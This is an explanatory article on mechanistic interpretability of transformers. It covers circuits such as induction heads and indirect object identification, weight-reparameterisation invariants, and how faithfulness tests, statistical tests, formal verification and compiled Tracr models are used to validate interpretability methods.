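# Invariants as explanations of neural networks, and how to validate interpretability methods against known circuits

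## Circuits, invariants and what a faithful explanation is

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that aims to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them gradually until the outputs fit the examples. The trained weights encode a procedure that nobody wrote or documented. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares explaining a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

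A network's input-output function maps each input to an output, and its mechanism is the series of internal steps that produces that output. Different mechanisms can implement the same function. Two pocket calculators, for example, could give identical answers even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up products in a stored table. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the steps the network performs, so a description that predicts every output correctly can still be unfaithful.

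Most explanations in interpretability identify parts of a network and describe what each one does. Some researchers instead study invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under a specified change. For example, the eigenvalues of a matrix (the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not turn) stay the same when we rewrite the matrix in different coordinates. It is an open question whether such quantities explain how a network produces its behaviour or only label it.

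### How a transformer is put together

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. Such a model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. This vector starts as a list of numbers looked up for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. Rai and colleagues write the update at layer l as

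h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + f^l

where h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and f is what its MLP adds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a pair of linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, and it works on each position separately. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) therefore treats the stream as a communication channel. A head in a later layer can use what an earlier head wrote if it reads from the same directions.

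Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Each has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the stream vector x_i at the receiving position into a query, W_K turns the vector x_j at each position it may look at into a key, and the match between the two sets the attention score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

A function called softmax converts the scores (divided by a constant) into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The remaining matrices, W_V and W_O, settle what the head then adds at position i:

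output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Because the matrices occur only in pairs in both formulas, Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two products. The query-key matrix, W_Q^T W_K, governs which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix, W_O W_V, governs what it writes from those positions. Authors who write vectors as rows transpose W_K instead of W_Q, but the object is the same. The formulas leave out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the input each time a layer reads the stream.

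### Two standard circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The smallest well-known example has two attention heads.

Rai and colleagues illustrate induction heads with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A good guess for the next token is "urs". In an early layer, a previous token head writes at each position which token came just before, so the position of "urs" carries the information "preceded by D". At the final "D", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this information, so it attends to "urs" and copies it into the prediction. In general, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This mechanism needs two layers because the induction head depends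 on what the previous token head has written.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour so that they could find them in models too large for this kind of weight-by-weight analysis. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one in the previous repetition, and if its output raises that token's logit. They argued that these heads might be responsible for most of the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on. They rate their evidence for this as causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

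Later work has closed part of that gap for one narrow task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

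The other standard circuit, which is much larger, performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

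Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the logits, asking at each step which heads the later ones depended on, and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes carry the main story:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down its position, which marks the name as a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last token, "to". They pick up that signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, so that these attend less to "John".
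- Name mover heads also work at the last token. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

To check the account, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference was then 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46.

That is a good result, but the same paper gives reasons to treat it with caution. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. They also found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model by very different amounts, with a gap of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. So the circuit does the task nearly as well as the model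 but leaves out components the model can use. The account also doesn't cover the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout, even though the model can't do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

IOI remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small because the right answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

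GPT-2 small, however, is the product of one training run. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads that act directly on the logits, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. Schiffman (2026) warns in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that anyone who studies a single network risks describing "accidents of one training run". Training rewards the right outputs, and many different internal arrangements may produce them. An accurate map of one arrangement could therefore tell us almost nothing about the next model. This worry is the main reason for studying invariants.

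### The same function in different weights

A milder version of the problem arises without a second training run, because the weights of even one network are not unique. As an example, we can use a toy head that works with vectors of two numbers, writing diag(a, b) for the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| | W_Q | W_K | W_Q^T W_K | Norm of W_Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
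| Version 1 | diag(2, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 2.24 |
| Version 2 | diag(0.5, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 1.12 |

Both versions compute the same attention score for every pair of inputs, so no experiment on the outputs could distinguish them. Changing from one version to the other halves the norm of W_Q (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) but leaves the query-key product unchanged, so the product is an invariant of the change.

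Such a change is a reparameterisation, a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs the same. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) state the condition formally as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x and every setting θ of the weights, where g is the change. Transformers allow many reparameterisations. For example, W_K can be multiplied by any invertible matrix of the head's size if W_Q is adjusted to undo it, and the same works for W_V and W_O. Reordering the neurons of an MLP, together with their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged. So does reordering the heads within a layer, because the layer sums their outputs (*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, 2026). The numbers that the IOI circuit uses for heads within a layer are therefore arbitrary, but reordering the heads doesn't affect whether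 the layer contains one that copies names.

Whether a quantity is invariant depends on the change of coordinates. A change of coordinates inside the head leaves the query-key product M unchanged. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can also rotate the whole residual stream without affecting behaviour, if one rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Under such a rotation R, M becomes R M R^T. This changes M's entries but not its eigenvalues, which are therefore invariant under both changes.

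Ignoring all this can lead to bad choices about which parts of a network to delete. A common way to shrink a network is to rank its heads by gradient size (how strongly the error responds to small changes in a head's weights) and delete the lowest. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled query and key weights head by head, much as in the table, verified that the predictions had not changed, and ranked the heads again. For a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, the two rankings each picked 22 heads for deletion and disagreed on four of them. One pruned model then scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about what guessing would achieve. This was the largest gap among 14 comparisons in a single-author preprint, so it should not be taken as typical. Mathematically, though, suitable rescalings can put the heads in any order as long as the gradients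 are not zero, so the function does not determine the raw ranking.

### What "invariant" can mean

Papers use the word in at least three senses, and a result in one of them does not carry over to the others.

The query-key product is invariant in the sense just described, because a reparameterisation leaves it unchanged. One can prove this algebraically, without training a network.

Schiffman uses "invariant" to mean something that recurs across training runs. He trained three one-layer transformers from different random starting weights on sequences from a four-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The learned weights had almost no similarity across runs, but when he fitted a linear map to a small subspace of each network's activations, the eigenvalues of the three maps closely agreed. He observed this agreement in three runs, but no theorem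 guarantees it, so a fourth run could differ. The eigenvalues also matched those of the Markov chain itself, so the agreement may come more from the task than from a shared way of solving it.

In the strictest sense, an invariant is a quantity that the input-output function alone determines, so any two networks with the same architecture and outputs must share it. Reparameterisation leaves every such quantity unchanged, but it also preserves some quantities that the function does not determine. For example, suppose two heads always attend to the same places and both have output-value matrix B. Changing one matrix to 2B and the other to zero leaves the layer's output the same. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) contains a theorem that rules out such cases by assuming that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a query-key product.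 Under these assumptions, the function of a grouped-query attention layer (one in which several heads share keys and values) determines the query-key and output-value products of its heads. The theorem applies only to a single layer. In a whole network, that layer's outputs are internal activations, which the final outputs do not necessarily determine.

A quantity that the function alone determines has the same value for two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps, like the two calculators. We therefore cannot use it to find out which steps either network takes.

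### What an invariant is supposed to do

The weakest claim for an invariant is that it identifies a model or part of one. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) proposes an "invariant signature" for each head, consisting of the eigenvalues of its query-key matrix, the singular values of its output-value matrix and one measure of how the two interact. Such a signature might show that two files hold the same network written in different coordinates, even if nobody knew what the heads were for.

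A stronger claim is that the invariant predicts a fact about a component. Bento computes a number, ρ, from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. It measures how much a head's attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low ρ tended to score high on the repeated-random-sequence test for induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. But Bento cautions that ρ measures how much a head can use distance, not how much it does, and that a low ρ is not enough to make a head an induction head.

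The strongest claim is that the invariant explains how a behaviour arises, and neither a signature nor a correlation is enough to establish it. For example, the IOI circuit contains heads that pass the usual test for induction heads, so a perfect predictor of that test would pick them out. But someone who knew only the label "induction head" would get their role in the IOI task wrong. Their output there points to the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass this pointer on. The heads do not supply the next token by copying what came after that "John". Wang and colleagues learned this by feeding in outputs from sentences where the position or the name was different, and found that the position mattered and the name hardly did.

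To support the strongest claim, researchers must identify which internal steps the invariant describes, intervene on those steps, and show that the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can use ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, or an interchange intervention, which replaces it with the component's activation on another input. Intervening on an invariant is harder than intervening on an attention head, because changing an eigenvalue means changing its matrix, which may also change other properties that affect the output.

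## Testing an explanation by changing activations

An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular input. To test an explanation, researchers run the network, overwrite some of its activations partway through, let the later layers finish the computation, and see how the output changes. For example, if the explanation is that two attention heads do a task between them, performance on the task should drop a lot when those heads are overwritten and only a little when everything else is. These tests differ in what the researchers overwrite, what they replace it with, and what the explanation has to predict.

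### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets an activation to zero, but zero isn't a neutral value for most components. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every sentence and later layers rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input that never occurs in normal use, so the model may fail even though the neuron carries no information about the task. Adding random noise to the vectors at the start of the network has a similar weakness.

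Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on one other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that both methods keep the network closer to its normal range and delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. In the IOI task, for example, a name should still come next in the sentences with unrelated names, so the replacement activations carry that information. Zero ablation would destroy it, so a circuit tested that way has to include the parts that work out that a name is due, whereas under mean ablation it only has to determine which name.

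Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Researchers pair a clean prompt with a nearly identical corrupt prompt that has a different right answer, such as a sentence in which John gives Mary a drink and one in which Mary gives it to John. Copying an activation from the corrupt run into the clean run shows whether the clean prompt's answer depends on that activation, while copying the clean activation into the corrupt run shows whether it is enough to restore that answer.

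If researchers test a whole circuit by copying its clean activations into a corrupt run, the clean information can spread to components outside the circuit, which may help produce the answer. If they instead run the clean prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit, the clean information can reach the output only through the circuit.

Researchers can also choose whether to replace a node, an edge or a whole path. Replacing a node, such as a head's output, affects every later component that uses it. Replacing an edge directly changes the input to only one later component. Replacing a whole path from input to output is the most specific option, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this often takes too much compute.

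### Testing what a component does

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Causal abstraction, a theory Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since about 2020, addresses this by treating an explanation as a small program with named intermediate variables. The researcher assigns each variable to a place in the network and tests the assignment with interchange interventions.

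Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One explanation is that it computes a + b, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite those neurons with their activations from a run on 4, 5, 7. If they store a + b, they now hold 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. A rival explanation, in which the same neurons store b + c, predicts 1 + 12 = 13. Both explanations predict the same output when no activations are overwritten, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs on which the network's output matches the one the explanation predicts.

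A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the researcher has to guess where the network represents each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who guesses wrong can miss causal structure that is there. Geiger and co-authors (2025) have since extended the theory to cover activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in one framework where faithfulness is a matter of degree.

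One method in that framework is causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis into a list of activation swaps that should not affect the model's behaviour. If a neuron only registers whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 8 with its activation on 14 should make no difference. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation on any input should work. Researchers make all these swaps together, treating each path through the network separately, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. A drop means the swaps destroyed something the model uses and the hypothesis leaves out. Redwood Research tried the method on induction in a small language model and on a model that decides whether a string of parentheses balances.

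A causal scrubbing hypothesis is a claim that behaviour is invariant under a stated set of swaps. This invariance has to be tested by experiment because, unlike invariance under a reparameterisation, it isn't guaranteed by algebra. Most later circuit studies use a simplified version of causal scrubbing that tests only which connections matter, not what each component does.

### Scoring a circuit

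Researchers usually report faithfulness as a single number. They choose a measure of performance m, such as the average logit difference, and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

where "circuit alone" means that they ablate everything outside the circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as well as the full model.

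Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone scores 3.0, and the network with everything ablated scores 0.2. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.8/3.3, or 0.85. Now suppose the network scores 1.5 when we ablate everything in a different way, and the circuit alone still scores 3.0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. In practice, the circuit's score would probably change too.

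Miller and colleagues showed that the baseline depends on the type of ablation, using a circuit for recalling which of three sports a famous player plays. Mean ablation of the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement activations came from prompts about a player of a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and 0.07 for another circuit in a Gemma model. Both scores are poor, the first because a circuit that does the task far better than the model isn't doing what the model does.

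A circuit can score close to 1 even if it omits components that the model can use or includes components that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore added two more criteria for the IOI circuit. F(X) denotes the average logit difference when only the components in X are intact, C the circuit, M the full model, and X∖K the set X with the group K removed.

- The circuit is complete if removing any group K of its heads does about as much harm to the circuit as to the model, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K inside C.
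- The circuit is minimal if every head v in it matters in some situation, so that for each v there is a group K with a large value of |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

The group K is needed because heads can be redundant. If two heads can each do the same job, removing one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Similarly, some heads take over when the name movers are removed. A circuit without these backup heads could still have a high faithfulness score, but it would not be complete, because removing the name movers would ruin the circuit while hardly affecting the model.

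Checking completeness takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to search for bad cases instead of testing every subset.

### How far the scores depend on the test

The most systematic evidence on this question dates from 2024. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, to which Wang and colleagues had given a score of 87%. (This score is a plain ratio of logit differences, without the subtraction in the formula above.)

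Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this test is the closest to their claim. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, and using more sentences to compute the mean raised it.

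The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing percentages. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 1 and the circuit's were 3 and 2, both would average 2.5, so the circuit would recover 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first would give 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure for the IOI circuit.

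The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts. In the re-test, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average. That seems right to me only if the measure can handle prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

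 On such a prompt, a small absolute error becomes an enormous percentage.

Even when a network's program is known, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation procedure. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into weights. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit to score three automatic methods that rely on resampling, and had given them lower scores as a result. All three scored perfectly when compared with the resample-ablation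 circuit.

Faithfulness also depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of automatically discovered IOI circuits in GPT-2 on variants of the task. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text, and −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three people. The circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. All of these circuits are weak, so the comparison is better evidence about the discovery method than about the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

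### Statistical tests of known circuits

A score of 0.85 also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
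- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing most edges that the researchers have added at random.

| Known circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a sequence | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
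| Proportion of x's | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The Greater-Than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

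Only the circuits that people had deliberately built into a model passed every test, and no circuit from GPT-2 small passed any. But the equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would fail, and one that made large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not find enough evidence to reject the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real departure from it.

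Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size, so they are not arbitrary pieces of the network. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

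With resample ablation, knocking out the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Stricter standards

The tests so far mostly compare final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, whose first version also dates from 2024, require an explanation to match the network at every step. They split both the network and the explanatory program into the same number of steps. A function α_i translates the network's activations after step i into the program's symbols, and a function γ_i translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

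- Prefix equivalence: if we run the first i steps of the network and translate the result, we get what the first i steps of the program produce.
- Component equivalence: if we translate the network's state before step i and run only that step of the program, we get the translation of the network's state after step i.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program runs the first i steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the output is the same as before.
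- Component replaceability: if the program runs only step i and the network does the rest, the output is again the same.

Each has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs. For example, prefix equivalence requires

Pr[α_i(t_≤i(x)) = h_≤i(α_0(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

where t_≤i and h_≤i are the first i steps of the network and the program. The axioms about prefixes are needed because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing tend to omit any direct comparison of the internal states.

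To check an axiom, Palumbo and colleagues count violations on test inputs and compute a confidence interval for ε, so the guarantee is statistical and covers only inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. They applied the method to a network that does modular addition and to a transformer with two blocks that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer appears to try the possible assignments of true and false. Both networks are tiny. Palumbo and colleagues also say their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient.

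Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. In this way they can certify that the outputs of the circuit and the model never differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in the region. They can also certify that the circuit stays within δ of the model whichever activations they patch into the rest of the network, as long as some input in the region produces those activations. This covers resample ablation with any input from the region. It does not in general cover mean ablation, because there may be no single input that produces the average activations. (Compact proofs, a related approach, use an explanation to shorten a formal proof of a network's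 accuracy.)

Their toy example shows what such a proof leaves open. Six components receive two bits, x1 and x2, and the network XORs their outputs, giving 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 output x1, v4 and v5 output x1 XOR x2, and v6 outputs 0. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the network outputs x2.

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 exactly. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together doesn't, because v1 is enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a stronger form of minimality, subset-minimality, which holds when removing any group of components breaks the circuit. The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} are both subset-minimal and correct on every possible input, yet they have no component in common. A proof of faithfulness and subset-minimality therefore doesn't single out one circuit, which is one way an explanation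 can pass both checks and still be wrong.

Verification also takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues worked with vision models, and according to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the need for exact verifiers limits the approach to small models and to datasets of digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

Anani and colleagues certify something different, namely that the discovery method would return the same circuit if the examples changed slightly. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the discovery method on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with a statistical margin. The decision then stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original, where

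r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These values give a ratio of about 1.17, so r = 1 and the certificate covers a change to a single image. Larger datasets allowed radii of up to 59.

This method scales much better. Anani and colleagues applied it to standard image classifiers such as ResNet-101 and to GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary method needed 30%.

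A stable circuit can still be unfaithful to the model, as the image results show. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not accurately describe what the model does on those photographs. Anani and colleagues read the result as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, but they test each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would therefore get a perfect score for crocodiles.

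### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another way to meet a strict standard is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well under mean ablation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss.

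One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching type of quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Even so, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires that activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable, and the circuits satisfy this for some tasks but not all. It also requires that a component outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues tested only the average value, and in early experiments they found the full requirement much harder to meet.

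They nevertheless defend mean ablation, arguing that unusual activations outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and that in that case those activations should usually make the circuit look worse. In case the average hides something important, they also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, and performance collapsed.

Activation patching can miss parts of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching activations from one prompt into the other doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name. That part then looks unnecessary, even though the model uses it.

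This last argument is convincing, but the claim that mean ablation rarely makes a circuit look better than it is is less certain. The IOI circuit scored well over 100% under mean ablation of edges, so ablating the rest of a network can improve performance, at least in a dense model.

Better evidence comes from a prediction about new inputs. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this on the model without ablating anything, and it made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

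The models are small, though. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability.

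## How models with a known mechanism are made, and how methods are scored on them

To test whether a method finds the right circuit, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. A faithfulness score isn't enough, because in an ordinary model nobody knows for certain what the right circuit is. Researchers can compile a program into weights, train a network to follow a chosen circuit, or use a circuit that people have worked out by hand in an ordinary model. The networks become more realistic from the first option to the third, but researchers are less certain of the mechanism.

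### Compiling a program into weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. Two operations together correspond to an attention head: select marks which positions each position reads from, and aggregate averages a variable over the marked positions.

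Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, explain how their compiler turns RASP programs into weights. Their main example is the proportion-of-x's program from the last section:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first computes which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It then translates each operation into a hand-designed MLP or attention block and arranges the blocks in layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. In this example, the input uses 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions, and is_x and frac_prevs use one each.

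The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. On the input "x a c x", the first MLP writes 1 into the is_x dimension at each x and leaves it at 0 elsewhere. The second attention layer then attends equally to all positions up to the current one and averages is_x over them.

| Token | is_x | Values averaged | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
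| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to make the weight on unselected positions negligible. Softmax weights also sum to one, so a head must always attend to some position. Tracr therefore puts a special token (left out of the table) at the start of every input, and a head attends to it when the program selects no other position.

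We know the mechanism of a compiled model for certain, right down to the individual matrices. This means that researchers can check a claim about what a head's query-key matrix does, as well as a claim about which heads matter. (Which edges belong to the circuit can still depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with this same program.)

Compiled weights, however, are very unlike trained ones. Most of them are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to represent more variables in the residual stream than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool could exploit this simple structure, so they regard success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Some methods could also fail on compiled models because they rely on properties that only trained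 networks have.

An easy way to remove part of the neatness is to rotate the residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues point out would hide which dimension holds which variable. A method based on the eigenvalues of the query-key matrices should give the same answer after the rotation, because those eigenvalues don't change, but a method that uses individual matrix entries might give a different one.

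Lindner and colleagues also tried to compress the residual stream. They trained a single matrix to map all the variables into fewer dimensions and kept every other weight fixed. The training objective penalized differences from the original model at every layer as well as in the final output. The x-counting model needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to do the task about as well as before.

For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original stores each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single dimension. So compression, though only a mild step towards realism, made the program unreliable as a ground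 truth for scoring interpretability methods.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trained transformers ever run programs like these. Its method works in the opposite direction from Tracr, rewriting small trained transformers as programs in a broader dialect of RASP that allows arbitrary matrices and uneven attention. The rewriting is exact if a linear map can replace each layer normalisation, but the resulting program is enormous. The method then prunes the parts that make no causal difference and substitutes simple operations where possible. The final program counts as faithful if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

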